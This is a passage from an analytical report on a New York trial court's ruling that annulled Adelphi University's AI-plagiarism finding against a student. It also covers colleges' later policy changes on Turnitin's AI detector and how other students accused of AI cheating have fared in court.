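The last order refuses Newby's request for his tuition and fees, and Marber gave no reason for this. The refusal could be read as contradicting her statement that the petition "is GRANTED", since the petition included that request, but she did not order Adelphi to pay anything. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

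Marber also made no order about the zero on the essay. She neither told Adelphi to decide the case again nor expressly prohibited it from doing so, although Adelphi would presumably have to start with a new accusation.

### What Marber did not decide

Marber did not decide who wrote the essay. Kovac's (2026) report for the television station News 12, *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor*, gave a different impression. The opinion does include the phrase "human written", but Marber is quoting what the two detectors reported. Newby now has the same standing at Adelphi as a student who was never found responsible for plagiarism. This was the main thing he asked for, but Marber did not find that he wrote every sentence himself.

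The court also did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, although the two sides had argued about it. Marber mentions Turnitin only in her account of the facts, where she describes the 100% score, and she discusses no error rates or research. She criticizes LaCombe for ignoring results from two other detectors, which assumes that such results can be relevant evidence. This weakens the case for citing the ruling as a rejection of the technology.

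Marber did not forbid colleges to use detectors. Nothing in her reasoning would stop a college from finding a student responsible after running an essay through Turnitin, if it let the student bring an adviser, considered the contrary scores and sent the appeal to someone new, and if the professor did not then cast doubt on the accusation. She also left open whether a high score would be enough without other evidence, and how much weight to give a professor's judgment about whether an essay sounds like the student. Those questions are likely to matter more in future cases than most of what she decided.

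The court also left undecided whether Adelphi treated Newby unfairly because of his disability. Marber mentions his diagnosis and the Bridges programme as background but relies on neither in her reasons. She refused everything "not specifically addressed", but this does not decide the claim against him. The refusal covers applications, which are requests for orders, and the requests she lists do not include one for a finding of discrimination.

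### The ruling's weight in other cases

The ruling comes from a trial court, so it binds Newby and Adelphi but no other court. Another judge hearing a similar case, even in the same courthouse, can adopt Marber's reasoning if it is convincing and ignore it otherwise. Courts outside New York have even less reason to follow it, because Article 78 is a New York procedure.

The decision has somewhat more standing than most of its kind. It carries a note that it may be revised "before publication in the printed Official Reports", the state's official collection of court decisions. *Otero* and the NYU examination case of April 2026, *Fisher*, are marked "not selected for official publication". Selection makes a decision easier for lawyers to find and cite, but does not make a trial judge's view a binding rule.

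In *Fisher*, the New York Supreme Court in Manhattan did not cite Marber's ruling. The case involved no AI detector, so the omission is weak evidence of how other judges regard her ruling.

Some of Marber's reasons will be easier to reuse than others. Few professors send an accused student an email like Oelze's, so most colleges can distinguish their cases on that ground alone. The right to an adviser depends on each college's code. Marber's objection to LaCombe's double role could apply wherever a college promises an appeal and gives it to the official who made the original decision. Her point about contrary evidence is the most useful for students accused of using AI, because many of them can run the essay through another detector, as Newby's parents did. A college opposing any of these arguments can reply that Marber ruled before Adelphi had answered, and cite *Kickertz* to argue that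 she should have waited.

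## February 2026 onward: reactions to the ruling and changes in college rules

Newby was a second-year history major at Adelphi when his victory made the news in February. He told Newsday, "It feels incredible to finally have my name cleared," and told CBS News that the accusation had made him feel as if his life was over. In the CBS report, his father, Hunter, complained that a group had decided "arbitrarily and unilaterally" about a technology that nobody fully understands. His mother, Candace, said it had taken a court for her son to be heard.

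Lesko, their lawyer, called the opinion "really groundbreaking". He told Newsday that Adelphi and other colleges should overhaul their AI policies, and that many parents had contacted his firm about similar problems. Lesko had an interest in promoting his win, but Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* agreed with him, because American courts seldom overturn a college's finding of this kind. The reasoning was less groundbreaking than the result, since Marber applied a test that New York courts had used for decades.

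An Adelphi spokeswoman told Newsday that the university does not comment on litigation or individual cases, and that it was "evaluating the court's decision and will proceed accordingly."

### What it cost to win

Candace Newby put the family's legal costs at six figures. EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University* gave the amount as more than $100,000, which is probably her figure reworded. The family spent the equivalent of at least two years' tuition at Adelphi to remove a finding whose formal penalty was a three-hour workshop. They will presumably not get the money back, because each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers and Marber did not order Adelphi to pay anything.

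Few families could do the same, so for most accused students the college's internal appeal is in practice final. A student can bring an Article 78 case without a lawyer, and Newby had already found the Student Bill of Rights on his own when he asked for an appeal in December 2024. But a student suing without a lawyer would also have to meet a four-month deadline, set out the argument in legal form and answer the college's lawyers. Plagiarism Today advises students to focus on avoiding such disputes by not using AI, even for polishing, and by keeping a record of how they write, though it concedes that this puts an unfair burden on them.

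The cost of suing also weakens the ruling's effect on colleges. Hardly anyone will spend $100,000 to contest a required workshop, so a college that handles minor cases carelessly runs little risk of a lawsuit. Yet colleges tend to offer the fewest procedural protections in such cases.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Marber held no trial and made no finding about who wrote the essay, but CBS News reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI to cheat and that he "was able to prove it was all his work". Kovac used a looser word, *exonerated*, which is fair if it means that Adelphi's finding is gone, but many readers will have taken it to mean that the judge declared him innocent. The LongIsland.com article, *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, reported that a judge had cleared him of wrongdoing, and dated the ruling a day late.

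Plagiarism Today wrote that the judge had found the allegations "completely false". It cited Newsday, but Newsday's article attributes those words to Newby. The site also argued that the judge intervened because the dispute was about what had happened rather than what counts as plagiarism. Courts do defer less on questions of fact, but the judge never decided what had happened.

The errors in Steptoe's note matter more, because colleges may act on it. The law firm wrote that Adelphi found Newby responsible "following a misconduct hearing". The opinion records no hearing, and part of Newby's complaint was that he had no fair chance to be heard. A college lawyer who relied on the note might conclude that Adelphi lost despite holding a hearing, and that hearings therefore offer little protection. Steptoe also describes detector percentages as the likelihood that AI wrote a paper, which is not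 what Turnitin's score means.

### No known appeal or later citation

By early December 2026 there was no report that Adelphi had appealed, and no later court decision is known to have cited the ruling. In New York the losing side has 30 days to file a notice of appeal after the winner formally serves the order, so the deadline has almost certainly passed. Adelphi could have filed a notice that went unreported, and that appeal might still be pending. But Adelphi has since rewritten the rules that the case was about, which suggests it did not appeal.

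### What lawyers told colleges

In its 26 February note, LCW, which advises private schools in California, drew the narrow lesson that an appeal should be meaningful and heard by someone who had no part in the original decision. That lesson follows directly from Marber's criticism of LaCombe's double role.

Steptoe went further, advising colleges to treat detectors as screening tools and a flag as a reason to follow up with the student, to specify which uses of AI they permit, and to let accused students challenge the detector's reliability. Marber required none of this, but the advice is sensible and easy to carry out. If Adelphi had invited Newby to respond to the 100% score and recorded why it rejected his two contrary results, Marber could hardly have held that it ignored them.

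However, a right to challenge the detector is of little use to students without enough information. A first-year student cannot say much about a score without seeing the report, and the best figures on Turnitin's errors come from Turnitin itself. Colleges that take the advice seriously would have to give students the full report and any earlier work the professor used for comparison.

Cornell University changed a different part of the process in September 2026, when it adopted across the university a programme that offers students a restorative alternative to an integrity hearing, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Accepting Responsibility Program Entered Into Revised Code of Academic Integrity* (2026). The programme suits students who admit what they did. It would not have helped Newby, and its milder treatment can tempt innocent students to confess.

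### Adelphi's new rules

Adelphi's Faculty Senate approved a new academic integrity policy on 4 May 2026, a little over three months after the ruling. The approval is provisional and lasts only until the end of the autumn 2026 semester, according to the university's notice for a September workshop on the reasons for the change. The table compares the published policy with what happened to Newby.

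| Step | Newby's case, 2024 | Policy of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Oelze gave a zero before he met Newby | The professor posts no grade until the case and any appeal are over |
| Decision | Oelze and LaCombe each seem to have left it to the other | The reporting professor decides; the integrity officer has no say |
| Student's evidence | LaCombe did not mention the two 0% results | The professor must consider it before deciding |
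| Support | Newby complained that he had no adviser | An academic integrity advocate is available throughout |
| Appeal | LaCombe refused it, citing an unnamed group of faculty | Three people with no earlier part in the case, one of them a student, vote and give reasons |

Most of Marber's objections would fail in a case that followed these rules. A professor also could not be surprised by the outcome, as Oelze was, because professors now know that they make the decision.

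But this also means that a professor who has already concluded that a chatbot wrote an essay judges the student's reply, and an appeal does little to correct a wrong decision. The policy allows appeals on four grounds: a serious procedural error, bias, a penalty out of proportion to the violation, or new evidence that was unavailable earlier. A student cannot appeal on the ground that the professor misread the evidence. If Newby had given Oelze the two 0% results, and Oelze had read them and still believed Turnitin, Newby's complaint in December 2024 that the professor had "made a big mistake" would not be a ground for appeal today.

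LaCombe, who is still the integrity officer, can reject an appeal request that names no valid ground, lacks supporting information or arrives late. He also decides whether a procedural error was substantive or minor, but he cannot judge the merits of a case or vote on the panel. If a student wins on procedure, the panel sends the case back to the same professor. The deadline to appeal is five business days in the policy but three in the guidance that Adelphi University publishes for students.

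The university also rewrote the Code of Conduct, on which Newby had relied. The 2022 version applied to "academic misconduct matters". The version in force since 1 August 2026 omits that phrase and excludes matters for which another policy has its own procedure. The code's rights now cover an academic case only if the university refers it to the student conduct office. The written rule is now close to the reading that Marber rejected.

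Students in ordinary cases therefore lose the right to bring an adviser of their choice, which the Code of Conduct allows. The academic integrity policy instead provides an advocate appointed by the provost. But Adelphi may have left a loophole. Under the new code, the rights "outlined in this Policy will apply" in cases that stay with the professor. The same sentence appears in the academic integrity policy, where "this Policy" plainly refers to that policy. In the Code of Conduct, a student's lawyer could argue that it refers to the code itself.

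### When Adelphi now refers a case

Under Adelphi University's *Referred and Non-Referred Academic Integrity Violation Reports* (2026), the university refers a case when suspension or expulsion is possible. One example is a first report that AI largely generated a written assignment worth at least 10% of the course grade, if the student meant to conceal how he produced it. The published accounts do not give the weight of Newby's essay. If it was worth at least 10%, the same accusation today could put him at risk of suspension on a first report, though he would also get an adviser of his choice and the other rights in the Code of Conduct.

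The rules are now gentler on second violations, which no longer go automatically to the conduct office. Two dissimilar violations that are far apart may not count as a pattern, but a third violation report is "always sufficient" to establish one. Read literally, this includes reports that did not lead to a finding against the student. A student whose natural style a detector misclassifies as AI could therefore be reported several times because of the same error. Lying during the process also counts against a student, which is reasonable in itself but risky for someone who truthfully denies using AI and is not believed.

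Adelphi still uses Turnitin, but it tells professors to use no other detector, to support Turnitin's results with other evidence and never to report students in bulk because their scores pass some threshold. It also warns that Turnitin does not distinguish well between text that AI created and text that AI heavily revised. The university says professors should explain what made them suspicious, such as advanced terminology, inconsistent style or references the student has probably not read. Oelze gave much the same reasons in 2024, so his evidence would probably still satisfy the guidance.

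It is hard to tell how much of this the ruling caused. But the duty to consider the student's evidence and the independent appeal panel closely match her criticisms, and the timing makes some influence likely.

### Colleges that have dropped the detector

Washington State University (WSU) cancelled Turnitin's AI detector two weeks after the ruling, without mentioning the case. In a memo of 11 February, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), vice provost Bill Davis gave false positives as the main reason. Turnitin had analysed 148,547 pieces of WSU students' work in autumn 2024, and at a false positive rate of 1% it would have wrongly flagged about 1,485. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that people wrote all of the work. If AI wrote a fifth of it, and the true rate was the 0.51% that Turnitin measured in its own tests,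 the number would still be about 600.

Davis also reported that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before WSU's hearing boards ended in a finding of not responsible because the instructor had offered only a detector result as evidence. The university already prohibited instructors from relying on a detector result alone, but these students still had to go through a hearing. The findings show that the evidence against them was insufficient, which does not prove that they were innocent.

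The timing also had a commercial cause. According to WSU Faculty Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), Davis said Turnitin had sold the detector and the plagiarism checker as a bundle, so WSU could not switch the detector off until the company separated them that year. Vanderbilt had already announced in August 2023 that it was disabling the feature, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a page that collects universities' statements. *Detectors Out* also quotes Yale's teaching centre, which does not endorse such software, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which decided not to offer it. Davis lists six more research universities that have banned the detector in integrity cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington.

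Later in 2026 several universities left Turnitin for a reason unrelated to false accusations. In July the company announced new user terms that would have allowed it to develop AI tools with students' submissions. After protests it postponed them until at least 1 September 2027, Carrillo (2026) reported in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper. The University of Southampton in England said in its *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* that it would not renew its contract beyond the 2026–27 academic year, because Turnitin still intended to introduce the terms. Turnitin denied the accusations against it, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026).

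Luckhurst (2026) reported in October, in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, that Newcastle and Westminster had also decided not to renew their contracts. By 23 November, University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin's software, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). These universities are reconsidering Turnitin as a whole, including the plagiarism checker, so their decisions are poor evidence that they distrust the AI detector.

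Capilano University in Canada ended its Turnitin licence in April 2026. The university's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) cites budget cuts, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the software works now that students have generative AI.

### The case for keeping it

Arcadia University in Pennsylvania tested the detector in spring 2026, held 13 workshops about it and decided to keep it. According to the university's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), it did so because the detector gave instructors more information about possible AI use and saved them from uploading students' work to unvetted websites. Instructors were to treat the percentage as a starting point for a conversation. Arcadia was content with the detector itself but suspended the service in June, after its lawyers read the new contract, which gave Turnitin a permanent licence to develop products with student papers.

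Some professors at WSU wanted Turnitin's AI detection back. In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, they pointed out that the memo's main complaint was about accusing students on a detector result alone, which the university already banned. They had used a flag as a reason to look harder, for example by comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing. They also asked how the university had measured the student distress that Davis described, and why it was buying more AI products while taking away a way to catch their misuse.

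Their strongest argument concerns what would replace the detector. Professors without a detector will still have suspicions, and many readers are worse at recognising AI text than the better programs are. Davis accepts that even expert readers make mistakes, and concludes that suspicion is not enough for a finding either. That position is consistent, but instructors would then need a confession, an invented reference or some record of how the student worked, and many students who used AI will leave none of these.

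A recent case at Dartmouth College involved a fuller inquiry. The college's provost, Santiago Schnell, resigned on 28 October 2026 after a faculty-led committee concluded that he had "used AI to meaningfully alter his writing". Williams (2026), in *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*, reported the detector's role. The committee also examined his available chat logs, according to Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*. Unlike a detector score, logs can show what a person asked an AI model to do. But a college is unlikely to put that much work into every first-year essay, and a student who has never used a chatbot has no logs to offer.

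### Supervised, handwritten and oral work

Davis and Steptoe would both rather have professors change assignments than investigate students' work afterwards. Steptoe suggests supervised writing in class, oral exams and essays submitted in several drafts. He notes that sales of "blue books", the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, have risen significantly. Davis recommends the University of Sydney's approach, which separates assessments that are secured against AI from those that are not. Neither gives figures on whether such changes reduce cheating or help students learn.

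Professors seem to want more work of this kind. University of Michigan faculty voted 1,711 to 356, with 269 abstentions, for a motion titled "A Call for GenAI-Free Zones" (University of Michigan Faculty Senate, *University Senate vote results April 27 2026*, 2026).

The extra work of oral exams falls largely on teachers. Examining 30 students for 15 minutes each takes a professor seven and a half hours, before any preparation or marking. Britt Paris of the American Association of University Professors told Newsday that many part-time instructors earn only about $2,000 per course, and that redesigning courses because of AI has already added greatly to their work. James Brusseau, the Pace University philosopher, told the newspaper that an AI tool could reduce this work by conducting the oral exam, assessing the answers as the student speaks and asking for more where needed. He thinks this makes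 it almost impossible for students to use AI for their answers. However, software would again be making the first judgement of a student, and it may have its own difficulties with unusual speech.

Online courses can't easily adopt any of this, as the professors at WSU pointed out, and neither can programmes built around long pieces of writing. A one-hour examination does not test whether a student can research a question for three weeks. Examinations also don't stop all cheating. In *Fisher*, the New York Supreme Court case, New York University had concluded that someone else completed a nursing student's examinations in several courses.

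Newby's disability accommodations for supervised assessment were 50% more time and a smaller room with its own supervisor. A college that moves its essays into the classroom will have to arrange such accommodations far more often. Handwritten work in class would protect Newby from a false accusation about a take-home essay, but it would also take away the time and tutoring that help him do his best work. An oral examination might suit him even less, because he also has an auditory processing disorder, as his mother told Newsday. A college could let him bring a tutor into the room, but this would be harder to accommodate than extra time because the college would have to decide how much of the tutor's help the grade should reflect.

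## How other students accused of using AI have fared in court

Newby is the only student known to have won a final court ruling against a finding of AI misconduct. At least six others have sued, five in the United States and one in Dubai. Two have lost, and the other four cases have no known final result.

### Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota

Yang's case is the closest to Newby's, because he was also a university student who denied using AI and asked a state court to overturn the finding. But he had far more to lose, as a third-year doctoral student in health economics at a public university. He appears to be the first student the university expelled over AI, according to Best of SNO, a showcase for student journalism.

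On 5 August 2024 he took an eight-hour examination that he had to pass to continue. Students could use class materials but not "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools, such as ChatGPT". The four faculty members who graded it thought his answers did not match his earlier writing and included ideas from outside the course. Oelze had made much the same complaints about Newby's essay. But the Minnesota graders also compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, with several exact matches, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

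Exact matches are better evidence than an impression of style, because a panel can read the two texts side by side, as it could with a plagiarism checker's report. Their weight depends on how long the matches are and how unusual the wording is, since two economists answering the same technical question will share some phrases without copying. The graders could have checked for this by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of the other students, but neither LCW nor Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, mentions such a comparison.

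Yang and the department already had reasons to distrust each other. A year earlier, he had handed in homework containing the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai", according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. He said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. Yang also won an appeal over his funding and received an apology. That dispute may help explain why he later accused his graders of bias.

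The university gave Yang a much fuller procedure than Newby had. He met the office that handles student conduct, sent it a 35-page defence and chose a formal hearing over an informal resolution that would also have meant expulsion. At the hearing on 15 November 2024, an advocate represented him before five faculty members and students, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. When the advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the graders' comparison, the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence". The rule was reasonable, since Yang could have prepared examples beforehand, but a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and several new ones might have shown how strong the matches were as evidence.

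All five members found against Yang and ordered his expulsion. A vice provost upheld the expulsion on 7 January 2025, and Yang lost his student immigration status and his right to stay in the country.

Accounts differ on whether the panel relied on an AI detector. *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion piece in Minding the Campus, says the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero. Brown writes that the panel did not rely on detector evidence and cited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, irrelevant sources, missing citations and Yang's inconsistent testimony. Brown, who reported on the appeal ruling, is probably right about the panel's reasons. But the panel had admitted an AI probability score over Yang's objection, so its members knew the score when they judged the other evidence.

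### Yang's lawsuits

Yang filed at least four lawsuits and a separate complaint about his personal data. In the federal case, *Yang v. Neprash*, he sought more than $4 million, a return to his doctoral programme and a clean record. On 10 January 2025, two days after he filed the case, a judge refused his requests for an immediate order, according to PacerMonitor's *Yang v. University of Minnesota* (2025).

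Yang argued that the university had violated his rights to substantive and procedural due process. Substantive due process protects people from arbitrary government decisions, even those made after a fair hearing. A student must show that officials acted in bad faith or departed substantially from accepted academic norms, and the court found that Yang had shown neither. On procedural due process, the court held that he had received notice, a fair hearing, an advocate and an appeal. It also found this claim premature because he had not finished pursuing his remedies in Minnesota.

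The court dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. LCW writes that the dismissal was without prejudice, meaning that Yang could sue again. Mealey's, in *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025), reported that the court dismissed the substantive claim with prejudice, which would prevent Yang from bringing it again. The most likely explanation is that the court barred only the substantive claim and left Yang free to refile the premature one.

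Yang's petition to the Minnesota Court of Appeals was closer to Newby's Article 78 proceeding. The court ruled against him on 2 February 2026, five days after Marber ruled for Newby. Yang complained that the panel had interrupted him, limited his cross-examination and admitted unreliable material, and that the university had given him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing.

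The late link seems the most serious of these complaints, because a student needs to see the evidence against him to answer it. The judges said he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months and could contest them at a full hearing. They found that the university had followed its procedures and had substantial evidence that he had probably used AI.

In his data complaint, Yang argued that university staff had disclosed his private data by giving his work to ChatGPT and an AI detector. Judge Megan McKenzie rejected this argument in the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025). She found that most of his exhibits concerned the exam questions, which were not his data, and that the answers they showed did not identify him. She added that he had cited no law against using AI software to investigate cheating. Her order applies Minnesota's data law,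 and another accused student might get a different result if the essay had their name on it.

Some of Yang's other suits were still open in February 2026, according to Brown. No later appeal against his expulsion is known.

### The Hingham High School case

*Harris v. Adams* began earlier, with a history project at a public high school near Boston in autumn 2023. The student, identified in court papers as R.N.H., did not deny using AI. According to WBUR's *A Hingham high schooler was punished for using AI* (2024), his parents, Jennifer and Dale Harris, argued that he had used it to research and outline the project, and that the school had punished him unfairly and violated his civil rights.

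The family mainly argued that the district had no policy on using AI for such an assignment when the project began. District officials testified that students learn to recognise plagiarism and academic dishonesty, according to Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family's bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024). The family's argument has some force if the student only used AI to make an outline. But according to *School did nothing wrong when it punished student for using AI*, the case against him was that he "indiscriminately copied and pasted text", including facts the AI had made up. If so, the argument is much weaker, because an ordinary rule against plagiarism already covers pasting in text that the student did not write.

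The parents sued in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before a court has fully heard the case. They wanted the school to raise their son's grade and clear his disciplinary record in time for college applications. A federal judge refused on 20 November, finding that the school had reasonably concluded the student broke the rules.

The court also had to consider urgency, which the family had trouble showing. According to LCW's *Court Upholds Public School's Discipline for Student's AI Use*, the court reasoned that nobody could know whether one mark on a transcript would affect an application. It also feared that an injunction would encourage lawsuits over routine discipline.

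The refusal did not end the case. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* that the family could still gather evidence and possibly get a different result. In June 2026, GradPilot could not confirm a final outcome in its *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), the latest source on the case. GradPilot sells help with student essays and an AI check, so its list is more useful for finding cases than for settling disputed facts.

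### Thierry Rignol and Yale

Rignol, a French entrepreneur, paid Yale $208,500 in tuition for an executive MBA. In spring 2024 he took a four-hour exam at home that allowed books but not the internet or AI. A teaching assistant flagged only his exam out of 72, partly because his answers were unusually long.

The professor then found several other reasons for suspicion, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). GPTZero rated several answers as likely AI-written, and one overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question. Rignol had also done relatively badly on the question where AI was least useful. The teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, though nobody tested this.

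This evidence is not conclusive, but it is more varied than Oelze's complaints about voice and vocabulary. A naturally formal style might explain the GPTZero result but not the uneven marks. Rignol replied that the work was his own and that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers like him.

The case then became a dispute over Rignol's original exam file. Students had submitted their exams as PDFs, and in August Yale repeatedly asked him for the Microsoft Word document behind his. He did not explain until his hearing on 8 November that he had used Apple Pages instead. He sent the Pages file within an hour of the hearing. The committee also wanted to examine his laptop, and he asked whether it could do so the following week.

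That evening Yale found him responsible for "not being forthcoming", a separate violation, and suspended him for a year. Later in November the committee found that he had broken the examination rules and gave him an F.

This sequence is probably Rignol's best procedural argument. The notification letter, as eDiscovery Today quotes it, accused him of using AI, but Yale suspended him that evening for something else, before ruling on the AI charge. A student can hardly prepare a defence to a charge he learns of after the hearing. However, he had received several requests for the file, and a judge asked at a later hearing why a cooperative person would not simply have said that he used Pages.

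Rignol sued Yale in federal court in February 2025, arguing that it had used detectors that it knew were unreliable and that its own policies prohibited, according to Mealey's *Student Says Yale Improperly Suspended Him For AI Use* (2025). His argument about Yale's policies is close to Newby's about Adelphi's rules, and a court could decide it without ruling on detectors in general. His claims include breach of contract, discrimination and emotional distress, according to Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*. He has since added that Yale wanted to punish him for his conservative political views.

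In May 2025, Judge Sarah Russell refused to reinstate the suspended Yale student while his case continued. She reasoned that reinstatement would not exonerate him, keep the suspension secret or affect his visa, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). In November she paused discovery, the stage when each side obtains evidence from the other, while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case, as Steele (2025) reported in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*.

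By summer 2026 the case had 13 claims and 125 entries in the court's record, and no trial was near. No final ruling has been reported since. Newby's case took a little over six months from petition to judgment.

### Two American lawsuits from 2026

A University of Michigan student sued on 9 February 2026, 12 days after Marber's ruling. The university had put her on disciplinary probation for using AI to write course papers and required a 1,000-word reflective essay. She hoped to become a doctor, and her penalty, like Newby's workshop, was mild but could still damage a student's record.

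The Michigan student has generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and says that writing traits related to her disabilities could look like AI. She based her case on this argument, suing under two federal disability laws and for a violation of due process. Newby made a similar argument, but Marber did not rule on it.

According to GradPilot, the accusation involved no named detector. It rested on the instructor's judgement and on a comparison that the complaint calls circular, in which someone gave an AI model the student's outline and treated the similarity between its text and her paper as proof. If that description is accurate, the method was poor, because an AI model working from her outline would make the same points in the same order whoever had written the paper. Only a close match in wording that did not come from the outline would be useful evidence.

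GradPilot also reports that the court denied her a preliminary injunction in May. On 28 July Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let her sue under the name Jane Doe. The law professor Eugene Volokh published extracts from the order in Reason. Michelson wrote that the student's fears for her reputation were unsupported and that plaintiffs in disability cases commonly use their own names. Sensitive medical details do not always require anonymity, since a court can protect them in other ways.

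Russell had also refused Rignol anonymity. An accused student who sues in federal court must therefore usually expect to be publicly linked to an accusation that might otherwise have stayed confidential. This can harm the reputation the student is suing to protect. Newby sued in his own name, and anyone who searches for it will find the accusation as well as his victory.

The Michigan case was still at an early stage in the latest reports, with a motion to dismiss pending in June.

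Takashi Kato sued the Palo Alto school district in California in May 2026 under federal laws against sex and race discrimination in education. Turnitin had given his son's essay on *The Crucible* an AI score of 76%, GradPilot reports. He alleges that boys in the class were flagged far more often than girls, and that the school ran his son's handwritten rewrite through Turnitin without the family's consent.

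The figures from one class are unlikely to settle the claim about boys. If a detector flagged six essays at random in a class of 15 boys and 15 girls, at least five of the six would belong to boys about 8% of the time. Even a bigger gap could mean that more boys had used AI, so Kato would need to know which flags were wrong. No ruling in the case is known.

### The Dubai thesis

On 29 October 2026, Dubai's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student in law. According to Ali's *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct*, the dispute began on 7 December 2023, when the university's integrity officer told the student that his thesis was not his own work. An investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that he had generated parts of it with AI and copied other material without acknowledgement. A faculty committee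 dismissed him, and the university rejected his appeal.

The student asked the courts to order the university to reinstate him, let him finish the thesis, award his degree and pay him 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). The trial court ruled against him in February 2025. The appeal court then appointed an expert, who found inaccurate or fabricated references, as well as court rulings that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly.

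In his final appeal, the student argued that detectors were too unreliable to prove misconduct. The Court of Cassation ruled that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence, which was enough to establish misconduct, so it did not have to decide how accurate they are. Invented court rulings are a common sign of AI use, but they are a serious fault in a law thesis even if a person made them up. The university could therefore defend its decision without proving who or what had written each paragraph.

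The Dubai student also objected to the expert examining his thesis and its references, but the court held that checking them was relevant to the integrity of the work. His work was therefore examined more closely than Marber examined Newby's. He also lost his claim for money, because the university's decision was lawful, and the court ordered him to pay costs. The case had taken almost three years from the first accusation.

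### Whether procedure separates wins from losses

GradPilot argues that students win on due process grounds and that colleges win by following a proper procedure. Steptoe makes a related comparison between Newby and Yang, adding that Newby's professor, Oelze, used a detector while Yang's relied on his writing style and the content of his answers. This overstates the difference, since Oelze also relied on style and content.

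Courts have so far made final decisions on whether to uphold an AI finding in only three of these students' cases. Newby won, while Yang and the student in the Dubai case lost, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Newby's case differed from the other two in many ways besides the procedure, including the mild penalty and the email in which his accuser advised him how to contest the finding.

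Two New York decisions from around the same time, *Otero v. Pace* and *Fisher v. NYU*, add a little evidence, although both concerned exam misconduct that did not involve AI.

| Student | Institution | Main evidence | Procedure | Relief sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newby | Private | AI score; professor's judgement | Written objections; same official handled the appeal | Clean record; tuition refund | Finding annulled; no money |
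| Yang | Public | Matches with ChatGPT; graders' judgement; inconsistent testimony | Full hearing with an advocate; separate appeal | Reinstatement; clean record; over $4 million | Lost in state and federal court |
| Dubai student | University in Dubai | Invented references and rulings | Investigation; committee; internal appeal | Reinstatement; degree; $27,000 | Lost |
| Otero | Private | Her own admission | Pace skipped the integrity process after she refused to sign a form | Reinstatement | Pace must reconsider |
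| Fisher | Private | Computer records | Meeting; appeal to a vice dean | Reinstatement; clean record | Lost |

The two students who had some success, Newby and Otero, were the two whose colleges had failed, or appeared to have failed, to follow their own rules. This fits the theory, but two successes distributed at random among five cases would fall on those two one time in ten. The comparison is also partly circular, because courts usually explain a ruling for the student by finding the procedure faulty and a ruling for the college by finding it adequate. To test the theory properly, someone would have to rate the procedures without knowing the results.

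Such a rating might not divide the cases the same way. According to the New York Supreme Court, Fisher complained that he had inadequate notice and no chance to obtain representation before the meeting that led to his dismissal. A vice dean rejected his appeal three days after he wrote it. Newby had no adviser and received his refusal after two days. The procedures look rather similar on these points, although Fisher lost and Newby won.

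The quality of the evidence might explain much of the difference. In the three losses, the institution had something an outsider could check, such as text that matched ChatGPT's, a citation to a court ruling that did not exist, or a computer log. Adelphi had a professor's impressions and a score that nobody could explain, and it had not dealt with the two contrary scores. Good evidence also makes it easier for a college to hold a full hearing and give convincing reasons.

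Otero's case is the best reason to think that procedure matters apart from the strength of the evidence. She had admitted unauthorised communication during an examination, so the evidence against her was stronger than in any of the AI cases, but Moyne still sent the dismissal back to Pace. He also told Pace to reconsider her distress over the war in Gaza, where she had family near the border, and whether it had properly completed an earlier remediation plan. He said he was not dictating the outcome, so Pace could dismiss her again.

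Whether an institution is public or private has not predicted the result. Yang had constitutional rights that Newby lacked, but their only benefit to him was a hearing, which made his expulsion easier to defend.

The remedy a student seeks seems to matter more. Judges refused requests for early orders from Yang, the Harris family, Rignol and the Michigan student. These refusals are weak evidence of who will eventually win, because a student seeking an early order must show an urgent harm that a later judgment could not repair. No student in any of these cases is known to have won money from a court. Newby mainly asked for a clean record, which a judge could grant without deciding who wrote the essay or what his lost reputation was worth.

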